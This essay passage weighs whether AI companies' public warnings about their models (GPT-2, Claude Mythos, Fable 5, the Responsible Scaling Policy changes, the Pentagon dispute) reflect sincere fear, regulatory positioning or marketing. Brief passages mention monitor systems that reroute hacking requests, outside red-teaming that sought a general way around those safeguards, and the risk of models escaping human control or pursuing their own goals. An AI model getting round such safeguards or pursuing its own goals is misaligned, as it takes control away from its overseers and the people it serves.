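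Other researchers immediately suspected a stunt, and the technology publisher Packt collected some of their tweets. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI. The company, he said, had done good work, made it look more dangerous by withholding it, and got to talk about saving the world. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that academics who work on language had reacted mostly negatively, and that some thought OpenAI had withheld the model only to get media attention.

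OpenAI had reasons to want attention. It ended the GPT-2 announcement by saying it was hiring. A month later it created a for-profit arm, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. But OpenAI had no product to sell, and it eventually gave GPT-2 away, so if the warning was marketing, it was aimed at recruits and investors.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. By then its partners had tested some of the fears. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for an already public version about half its size. Another group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know about every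 threat.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, later called the fear "a misplaced worry", though he credited it with leading OpenAI to its current practice of releasing models gradually and learning from how people use them. In a 2025 post on safety, OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it was preparing for human-level AI to arrive in a single leap.

Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan the release, disputed that account. He said that nobody had based the caution on an expected leap and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He suspected that the company was now belittling its earlier caution to make faster releases look reasonable.

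Jack Clark, who also worked on the release, reached a more modest conclusion. In an essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), he wrote that well-founded forecasts about AI tend to come true, but that "we have a poor record" of predicting when the harm will come and how widespread and severe it will be.

These admissions show that OpenAI's warning was at least premature, but OpenAI may have sincerely believed it. The company spent months studying misuse with outside researchers, which it could have skipped if it only wanted headlines. Still, GPT-2 gave sceptics a precedent. Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who co-wrote the announcement, later helped to found Anthropic.

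### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could start fixing their software before criminals had similar tools.

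Two weeks later, Altman discussed Mythos on Core Memory's podcast *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he called the announcement "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, but "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He added that some people use safety as an excuse to keep AI in a few hands.

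Altman was wrong about who was paying, since the $100 million was the value of the free use that Anthropic had promised its partners. Once that ran out, they would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they put in and $125 for every million they got out, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best generally available model by early June. Anthropic also began selling a product that scans customers' code for flaws. Hacking is unusual among the dangers that AI executives describe, because an AI company can sell protection against it.

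Altman was talking about a competitor and had given similar warnings himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* cited his statements on extinction from 2015 and 2023, and his comparison of AI research to the Manhattan Project. OpenAI also gives only vetted users unrestricted access to its models' hacking abilities, as Axios noted in June.

### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence on two skills that an attacker needs. The first is finding a flaw in software, and the second is exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash a program or take control of a computer.

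For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen results from an earlier version of Mythos and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

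The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 major organizations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic and OpenAI were paying for much more searching, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. A startup called AISLE claimed that even small open-weight models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools.

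Epoch AI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that releasing them widely would probably force companies to fix flaws much faster. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found the model a step up from earlier ones. This evidence is more persuasive than praise from Anthropic's partners, who were using the model for free and included Amazon and Google, two large investors in Anthropic. But Wiblin, who had presented an explainer that some viewers found alarmist, was "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* on whether people had made too much of the model.

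Anthropic therefore had a real danger to warn about, although its claims that Mythos could exploit software flaws were better supported than its claims that Mythos could find them. Outsiders could test whether Mythos broke into computers, whereas OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 rested on a guess about what people might do with fluent text.

### The general release

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that releasing such abilities to everyone would require safeguards that it had "yet to develop". On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public and described its safeguards as "robust enough for a general release".

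The sudden change looked convenient. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Fable 5 was also the company's most expensive general release yet, at twice the price of Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A sceptic could conclude that Anthropic had called the model too dangerous to release only for as long as the claim was useful. Anthropic might also have lacked the computers to serve everyone in April. Even in June, it planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks, then remove it until it had more capacity.

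However, Anthropic added safeguards before releasing what it had called too dangerous. Separate AI systems monitor requests to Fable 5 and pass those about hacking, and most about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a general way around these safeguards, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours, though the AI Security Institute made some progress toward one. The company limited Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to approved organizations. Testing on this scale must have been well under way by 2 June, so the statement that day was probably more cautious than the facts warranted.

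The American government still thought the models risky. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that on 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic turned both off for everyone. They stayed off for 19 days. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, gives the grounds as national security. Officials may have had their own reasons, but a company that publicly describes its product as a threat to national security makes such an order more likely.

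### Warnings before the share sales

In early June, the same month it warned about Mythos, Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. Anthropic thought this was plausible but uncertain, and said it could lead to a loss of control. Days later, OpenAI predicted that recursive self-improvement would happen by March 2028. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* reported that both companies had suggested ways for the whole industry to slow down, and that both had just filed to sell shares.

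The idea that warning of a product's danger also advertises its power fits AI self-improvement unusually well. OpenAI treated self-improvement as a goal and promised an automated researcher that would speed up scientific discovery, so an investor could read about the danger and the product in the same forecast.

In an AFP story carried by The Star, Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticizes AI companies, called the talk of slowing down "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash". In his version, the companies were trying to seem responsible to people who already disliked AI. Marcus had also called OpenAI's 2025 safety post "marketing" and "a way to hype AGI", although the post played down the company's old fears. If both warnings and reassurances count as marketing, the label does little to explain why a company chose one over the other.

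The timing is also weaker evidence of marketing than it seems. OpenAI had been calling for an international authority that could limit AI's progress since 2023, three years before it filed to sell shares. If a company warns constantly, some of its warnings will come just before a share sale.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport called the practice "doom trolling". He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less careful carmakers existed. If AI companies believe their warnings, he argued, they should stop building AI and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders. This argument ignores the belief, which may be self-serving, that a careful company can make the race safer. It also assumes that anxiety makes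 shareholders richer, which Newport does not show.

### Does fear sell AI?

Ford would never run Newport's campaign, because nobody would buy the trucks. Defenders of the AI companies can fairly ask why warnings that would ruin any other manufacturer should help an AI company sell its products. Clark, now at Anthropic, had already made the same comparison in 2025, in a passage Willison quotes. He imagined Ford admitting that its cars might decide to run people over, to show how strange it is for AI developers to talk this way.

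The critics' best answer is that an AI model's dangers and uses can come from the same ability, whereas a truck's tendency to catch fire has nothing to do with its usefulness. A model that can exploit software flaws can also help to repair them. Makers of burglar alarms and antivirus software also use fear to sell, but they warn about burglars and hackers, not about their own products. Project Glasswing is closer to this kind of marketing than talk of extinction is, because Anthropic could plausibly say that other companies would soon build similar hacking tools.

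The warnings also seem a poor way to win over the public, because few Americans trust AI leaders. A quarter of respondents in Politico's September poll thought that talk of extinction was marketing, and people are less persuaded by advertising when they recognize it.

Above all, AI companies can show off their models' power without frightening anyone. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the payments company Stripe had used the model to update a 50-million-line program in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A business customer learns far more from that than from a forecast of extinction. Newport himself says that companies can promote even revolutionary AI products without mentioning existential harm. If he is right, a company that cared only about sales would have little reason to mention it.

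There appear to be no public data or studies that isolate the warnings' effect on investment, sales or job applications. Anthropic's revenue and valuation rose enormously while Amodei was issuing warnings, but its models were also improving quickly, and investors might have paid just as much if he had kept quiet. Nvidia became one of the world's most valuable companies by selling AI chips while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, criticized predictions of doom.

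A warning can increase sales, as it did in the experiment with smokers. This is probably because the warning makes the seller seem honest, not because the danger appeals to buyers.

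## What evidence could tell these explanations apart

Most public warnings are poor evidence of a company's motives. When Dario Amodei warns about AI in an interview, he could at once fear it, want rules that suit Anthropic, and know that the warning makes its models sound powerful. An executive with only one of these motives might say the same thing.

A useful test is whether the company would still give the warning if it had nothing to gain. A mainly sincere warning would continue even if no law could favor the company and no investor or customer was impressed. Warnings meant as regulatory positioning would stop once the company could no longer influence the rules, and warnings meant as marketing would stop once they no longer helped it sell, recruit or raise money. Nobody can run this test, but events sometimes come close. Amodei, for example, discussed the danger in 2013, before he had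 worked for any technology company.

The test can mislead if it removes only one gain at a time. If either favorable rules or publicity would be reason enough for a company to warn, it would continue after losing one of them. People within a company can also have different motives. Amodei might write an essay because he is afraid, while the sales staff send it to customers to impress them. The test therefore works better on a single decision, such as refusing a contract, than on a company's whole record.

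### How far evidence should change minds

Evidence helps to choose between explanations only if it is more likely under some than under others. Suppose someone starts out thinking the three explanations are equally likely, and a company then backs a bill that would bind it as tightly as its rivals. The middle column below gives an invented chance that the company would do this under each explanation. Multiplying each starting probability by that chance, and dividing by the total, gives the new probabilities:

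| Main motive | Starting probability | Chance of backing the bill | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere warning | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Regulatory positioning | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Marketing | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

A maker might be 90% likely to give an interview about extinction whichever of the three explanations is true. Even a hundred such interviews would then not help tell the explanations apart, because each one multiplies all three probabilities by 0.9 and leaves their proportions the same.

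Under the same assumptions, the company's refusal to back the bill would lower the probability of sincerity from 0.33 to 0.21. Treating support for such a bill as evidence of sincerity therefore requires treating a refusal as evidence against it.

People who start with different beliefs can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. A sceptic who initially gave sincerity a probability of 10%, and each of the two alternatives 45%, would raise sincerity to only 21% after the company backed the bill. A critic might also reject the middle column, arguing that a company seeking an advantage would back the bill just as readily as a sincere one because the bill would hurt open-weight developers more than the company itself. If so, the company's support would not help distinguish those two explanations, and people would have to examine the terms of the bill instead.

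### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how people's actions can reveal information that their words can't. In a version of his example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less productive worker is worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Education teaches nothing useful, and each year of it costs the productive worker 0.5 and the less productive worker 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. The productive worker studies because 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without education. The less productive worker doesn't, because studying would leave them with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Employers can therefore use education to tell which worker is more productive.

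The signal works because it costs one group more than the other, and not simply because it is expensive. For AI companies, the difference comes from what executives believe. Postponing a model loses the same revenue either way, but only executives who think the model is dangerous will feel that they are getting safety in return. A sacrifice reveals that belief if

R < C < R + S

where C is what the sacrifice costs, R is what the company gains from it in publicity or political favor, and S is the value that believers put on the extra safety. If C is less than R, a cynic would make the sacrifice too. If C is more than R + S, even a believer would not.

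Outsiders can rarely measure R. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Claude Mythos, for example, but it also got enormous attention.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI and described four kinds of costly signal. A company or government can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can pay a sunk cost at the start, such as building testing facilities, or accept installment costs that continue into the future, such as regular verification. It can also pay a reducible cost, which it may later recover, as when a developer invests in making its models easier to interpret. A promise is the easiest of these to fake, because the company suffers only if it breaks the promise and people care.

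### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Sincere warning | Regulatory positioning | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements | As worried as in public, or more | More about rivals and rules than danger | Calmer than in public |
| Timing | Follows new evidence of danger | Clusters around bills and hearings | Clusters around launches and fundraising |
| Statements under legal penalty | Much the same | Much the same | Milder |
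| Rules that bind the speaker | Supports some that hurt its own business | Supports those that hurt rivals more | Supports regulation in general, avoids details |
| Revenue or contracts | Gives some up for safety | Gives up what favorable rules would repay | Gives up what publicity would repay |
| Safety commitments under competition | Keeps them unless it thinks rivals would make the world less safe | Keeps those it wants to impose on everyone | Keeps them while they are cheap |
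| Accuracy of past warnings | Errs in both directions | Exaggerates the dangers of rivals' products | Exaggerates what its own products can do |

These are tendencies, and a company could act against any of them for unrelated reasons.

### What executives say, to whom and when

The founders' early emails, and the private fears that Jacob Coxon reported hearing, count against the idea that executives are calmer in private. But private statements can also be shaped to suit an audience. In a fundraising document that TechCrunch obtained in 2023, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This suggests that Anthropic expected investors to pay for a chance of winning a race. It doesn't show that the fear was insincere, since Amodei could believe both that someone would win and that the winner might cause a disaster.

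A company that warns often will sometimes issue a warning around the time of a share sale, as Anthropic did in June 2026. If it issues two prominent warnings a month, at random, it has about a 60% chance of issuing one within a week of any given date. A fair test would list all of a company's warnings, launches, funding rounds and hearings, and check whether the warnings coincide with the other events more often than they would by chance.

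Changes in a speaker's position are more informative. Altman supported licensing in 2023, when senators were receptive, but opposed it by 2025, when the administration opposed regulation. That change fits positioning better than sincerity, though he could have changed his mind about licenses without becoming less afraid of AI.

Some warnings came at a time a company would hardly have chosen. Coxon and Evan Hubinger made headlines weeks before Anthropic's expected prospectus, and State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out that banks managing a share sale try to prevent such headlines. This timing makes a planned stunt unlikely, but it is evidence more about the two researchers than about Anthropic's executives.

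The mention of extinction in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence, because securities law gives companies a reason to list every danger. Its statements to investors about its plans may be more revealing. Mowshowitz reads them as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. Weeks later, Amodei, its chief executive, asked for legal speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. On that reading, Anthropic told investors that its success depended on something Amodei wanted the law to restrain, though he may want a law because he thinks no company can hold back alone.

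### Rules and revenue

A company's support for a law is good evidence that its warnings are sincere only if complying would be expensive for the company. California's SB 53 mostly required what the leading developers already did, so endorsing it cost Anthropic little. Anthropic's qualified support for the stricter SB 1047 is better evidence, though it came after lawmakers had accepted many of the company's changes. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's and Google's opposition to SB 1047 is evidence against their sincerity, and the weak bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 is evidence against Anthropic's.

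In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic recommends that regulators try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. One would not expect this from a company trying to crush startups, but it is weak evidence because a footnote is easy to write.

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous. It said it had wanted to avoid speeding up the AI race. The delay may have cost Anthropic a great deal of revenue, but its strength as a costly signal depends on the loss the company expected when it decided to wait. That expected loss was probably smaller, because nobody knew in 2022 how popular chatbots would become.

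### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) documents the dispute that followed unusually well. Anthropic let the military use Claude for some purposes it denied ordinary customers, including offensive hacking. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

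Starting in December, Amodei exchanged emails with Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In his remark about reliability, he admitted a risk privately to a customer who wanted to use the product, and the remark matched what he said in public.

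On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other federal agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

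Losing the $200 million agreement would hardly have hurt a company whose revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Because Hegseth had made his threat explicit before Amodei refused, Anthropic knew the cost could be large. It may also have thought that he was bluffing or that a court would stop him. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, when he wrote that "we are very close here".

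In a memo justifying the designation, Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for its "own public relations". The refusal brought publicity, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. But Amodei had taken the same position in his emails before the press reported on the dispute in January. This is fairly close to a test of how the company acts without publicity, although Anthropic could have guessed that the dispute would become public. Regulatory positioning explains the refusal less well, since refusing antagonized the administration whose help Anthropic would need to get favorable federal rules.

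Two courts disagreed about what the government had punished. In August the district court found that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them in public. In September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported regulation. If the district court is right, speaking publicly about AI's dangers itself harmed Anthropic. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the company was punished for refusing the contract term, and its warnings may have done it no harm.

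Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Morse thought the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Whatever the court decides, Anthropic has already lost business. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic's models (Roytburg, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, 2026).

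The dispute was about how a customer could use Claude, not about whether AI might kill everyone. Someone could agree or refuse to help with mass surveillance whatever they believe about extinction. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will risk a lot of money for something it says it believes, but only indirect evidence that its leaders believe their warnings about extinction.

### Safety promises under competition

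On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave his ultimatum, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain dangerous abilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published that day, dropped the implied promise to pause.

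Anthropic had a mixed record of keeping the earlier policy. It activated stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, as the policy required. It also disclosed some minor failures in 2024, such as finishing a set of tests three days late. But eight days before it activated the stronger protections, it narrowed their security standard, which no longer required them to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

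Anthropic (2026) said it adopted the new policy because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no company could meet the highest security standards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. In July it acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", so nobody saw whether it would have kept its promise to pause.

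However, Anthropic's models were getting close to one of the old thresholds. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced to an acceptable level the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one. A company that kept its promises only when doing so was easy would also have made this change.

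In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund offer a more sympathetic interpretation. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to announce it. A footnote also let the company lower its standards if rivals didn't match them. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely. They disliked losing the promise but came to view the change more favorably, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz also thought it more honest to abandon the commitments openly than to break them silently later.

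Both a sincere company and a cynical one could have made this change. A sincere one might have feared that careless rivals would overtake it during a pause, while one that had made the promise as advertising would have wanted to drop it before it became expensive. Anthropic made the change openly, which slightly favors sincerity, since a cynical company could have kept the popular promise and relied on the footnote. But Williams and Freund observe that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and the new policy makes a pause less likely. Quartz (2026) reported that in June, just over three months after the change, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI.

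OpenAI had already made its promises depend on its rivals in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The same revision reduced its four risk levels to two, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Having fewer levels makes it harder for outsiders to see a model approaching the dangerous ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports are right, OpenAI was spending less time on safety checks as its models became more capable, which is hard to reconcile with a growing fear of them.

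Google DeepMind has a similar framework, and its leaders face the same competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Hassabis, like Amodei, had suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators were involved.

Keeping such promises will be weaker evidence of a company's motives in future, because new laws are making some of them compulsory and a company that obeys the law may only be avoiding a fine. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

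### Whether past warnings came true

A warning's accuracy is limited evidence of why a company issued it, though a company that uses fear as advertising has less reason to match its warnings to the evidence. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) noted that humanity had survived three years after the warnings of 2023 and that American unemployment was only 4.3%. However, the 2023 statement on extinction gave no date, and no one could confirm a prediction of extinction after it came true.

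Even an estimate with a deadline is hard to test by waiting. If one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, ten years of survival favors the second estimate by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.999 to 0.9).

Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to check, but some are still hard. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. Even after supporting a long laboratory trial, it couldn't make a strong case that the risk was high either, so it could not tell whether Amodei's warning had come true.

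Warnings about hacking have proved more accurate, as Mythos and the incidents of summer 2026 showed, but OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were premature. The next test may be Coxon's warning, cited in State of AI from the Wall Street Journal, that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 in the most aggressive scenarios. If that doesn't happen, it will count against his forecast, but it will be weak evidence that he was insincere, since he gave up valuable shares before issuing the warning.

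### Records that would reveal more

Internal documents showed what tobacco executives knew while they were denying it. The most useful documents from AI companies would show how they decide to issue warnings. These would include early drafts, messages between executives and publicity staff, and any research on how customers or investors react to talk of extinction. Philip Morris tested its explanations for supporting regulation on focus groups. If an AI company had tested its extinction warnings the same way and chosen the versions that made its product sound most powerful, that would be strong evidence that the warnings were marketing.

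People who sue the companies can demand such documents before trial. Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's early emails public, and Florida's attorney general and the subscribers in the antitrust case could seek newer ones. The companies can withhold confidential legal advice or settle before much comes out.

The Pentagon case shows how much a court record can leave out. The record contains Amodei's emails to Michael because the government had them, but few messages between Anthropic's own executives. A memo Amodei sent to employees on 27 February became part of the record only after the news site The Information published it. In the memo, he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon as "safety theater" and said the government disfavored Anthropic partly for supporting AI regulation. These statements match his public position, but he was writing to employees whose loyalty he needed.

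Lobbying files could show whether companies privately seek different rules from those they support in public. Federal lobbying reports list the issues and the money spent, but not the wording a company requested. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders mostly depend on leaks such as the one that exposed Anthropic's draft bill. Documents sent to government agencies are easier to get. Time obtained OpenAI's paper on Europe's AI Act through a request to the European Commission. Congressional committees could also subpoena companies for their copies of lobbying documents. The most revealing documents would be those in which a company asked for a change that mainly helped itself, such as moving a threshold so that a law covered a competitor but not the company.

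Records of how companies decide to release models would be the best evidence of how they act in private. Outside auditors may see some of these records, and employees could disclose others under the whistleblower protections in California's law. If a company had postponed a valuable model for safety reasons and never told the public, it would have accepted the loss without gaining any publicity.
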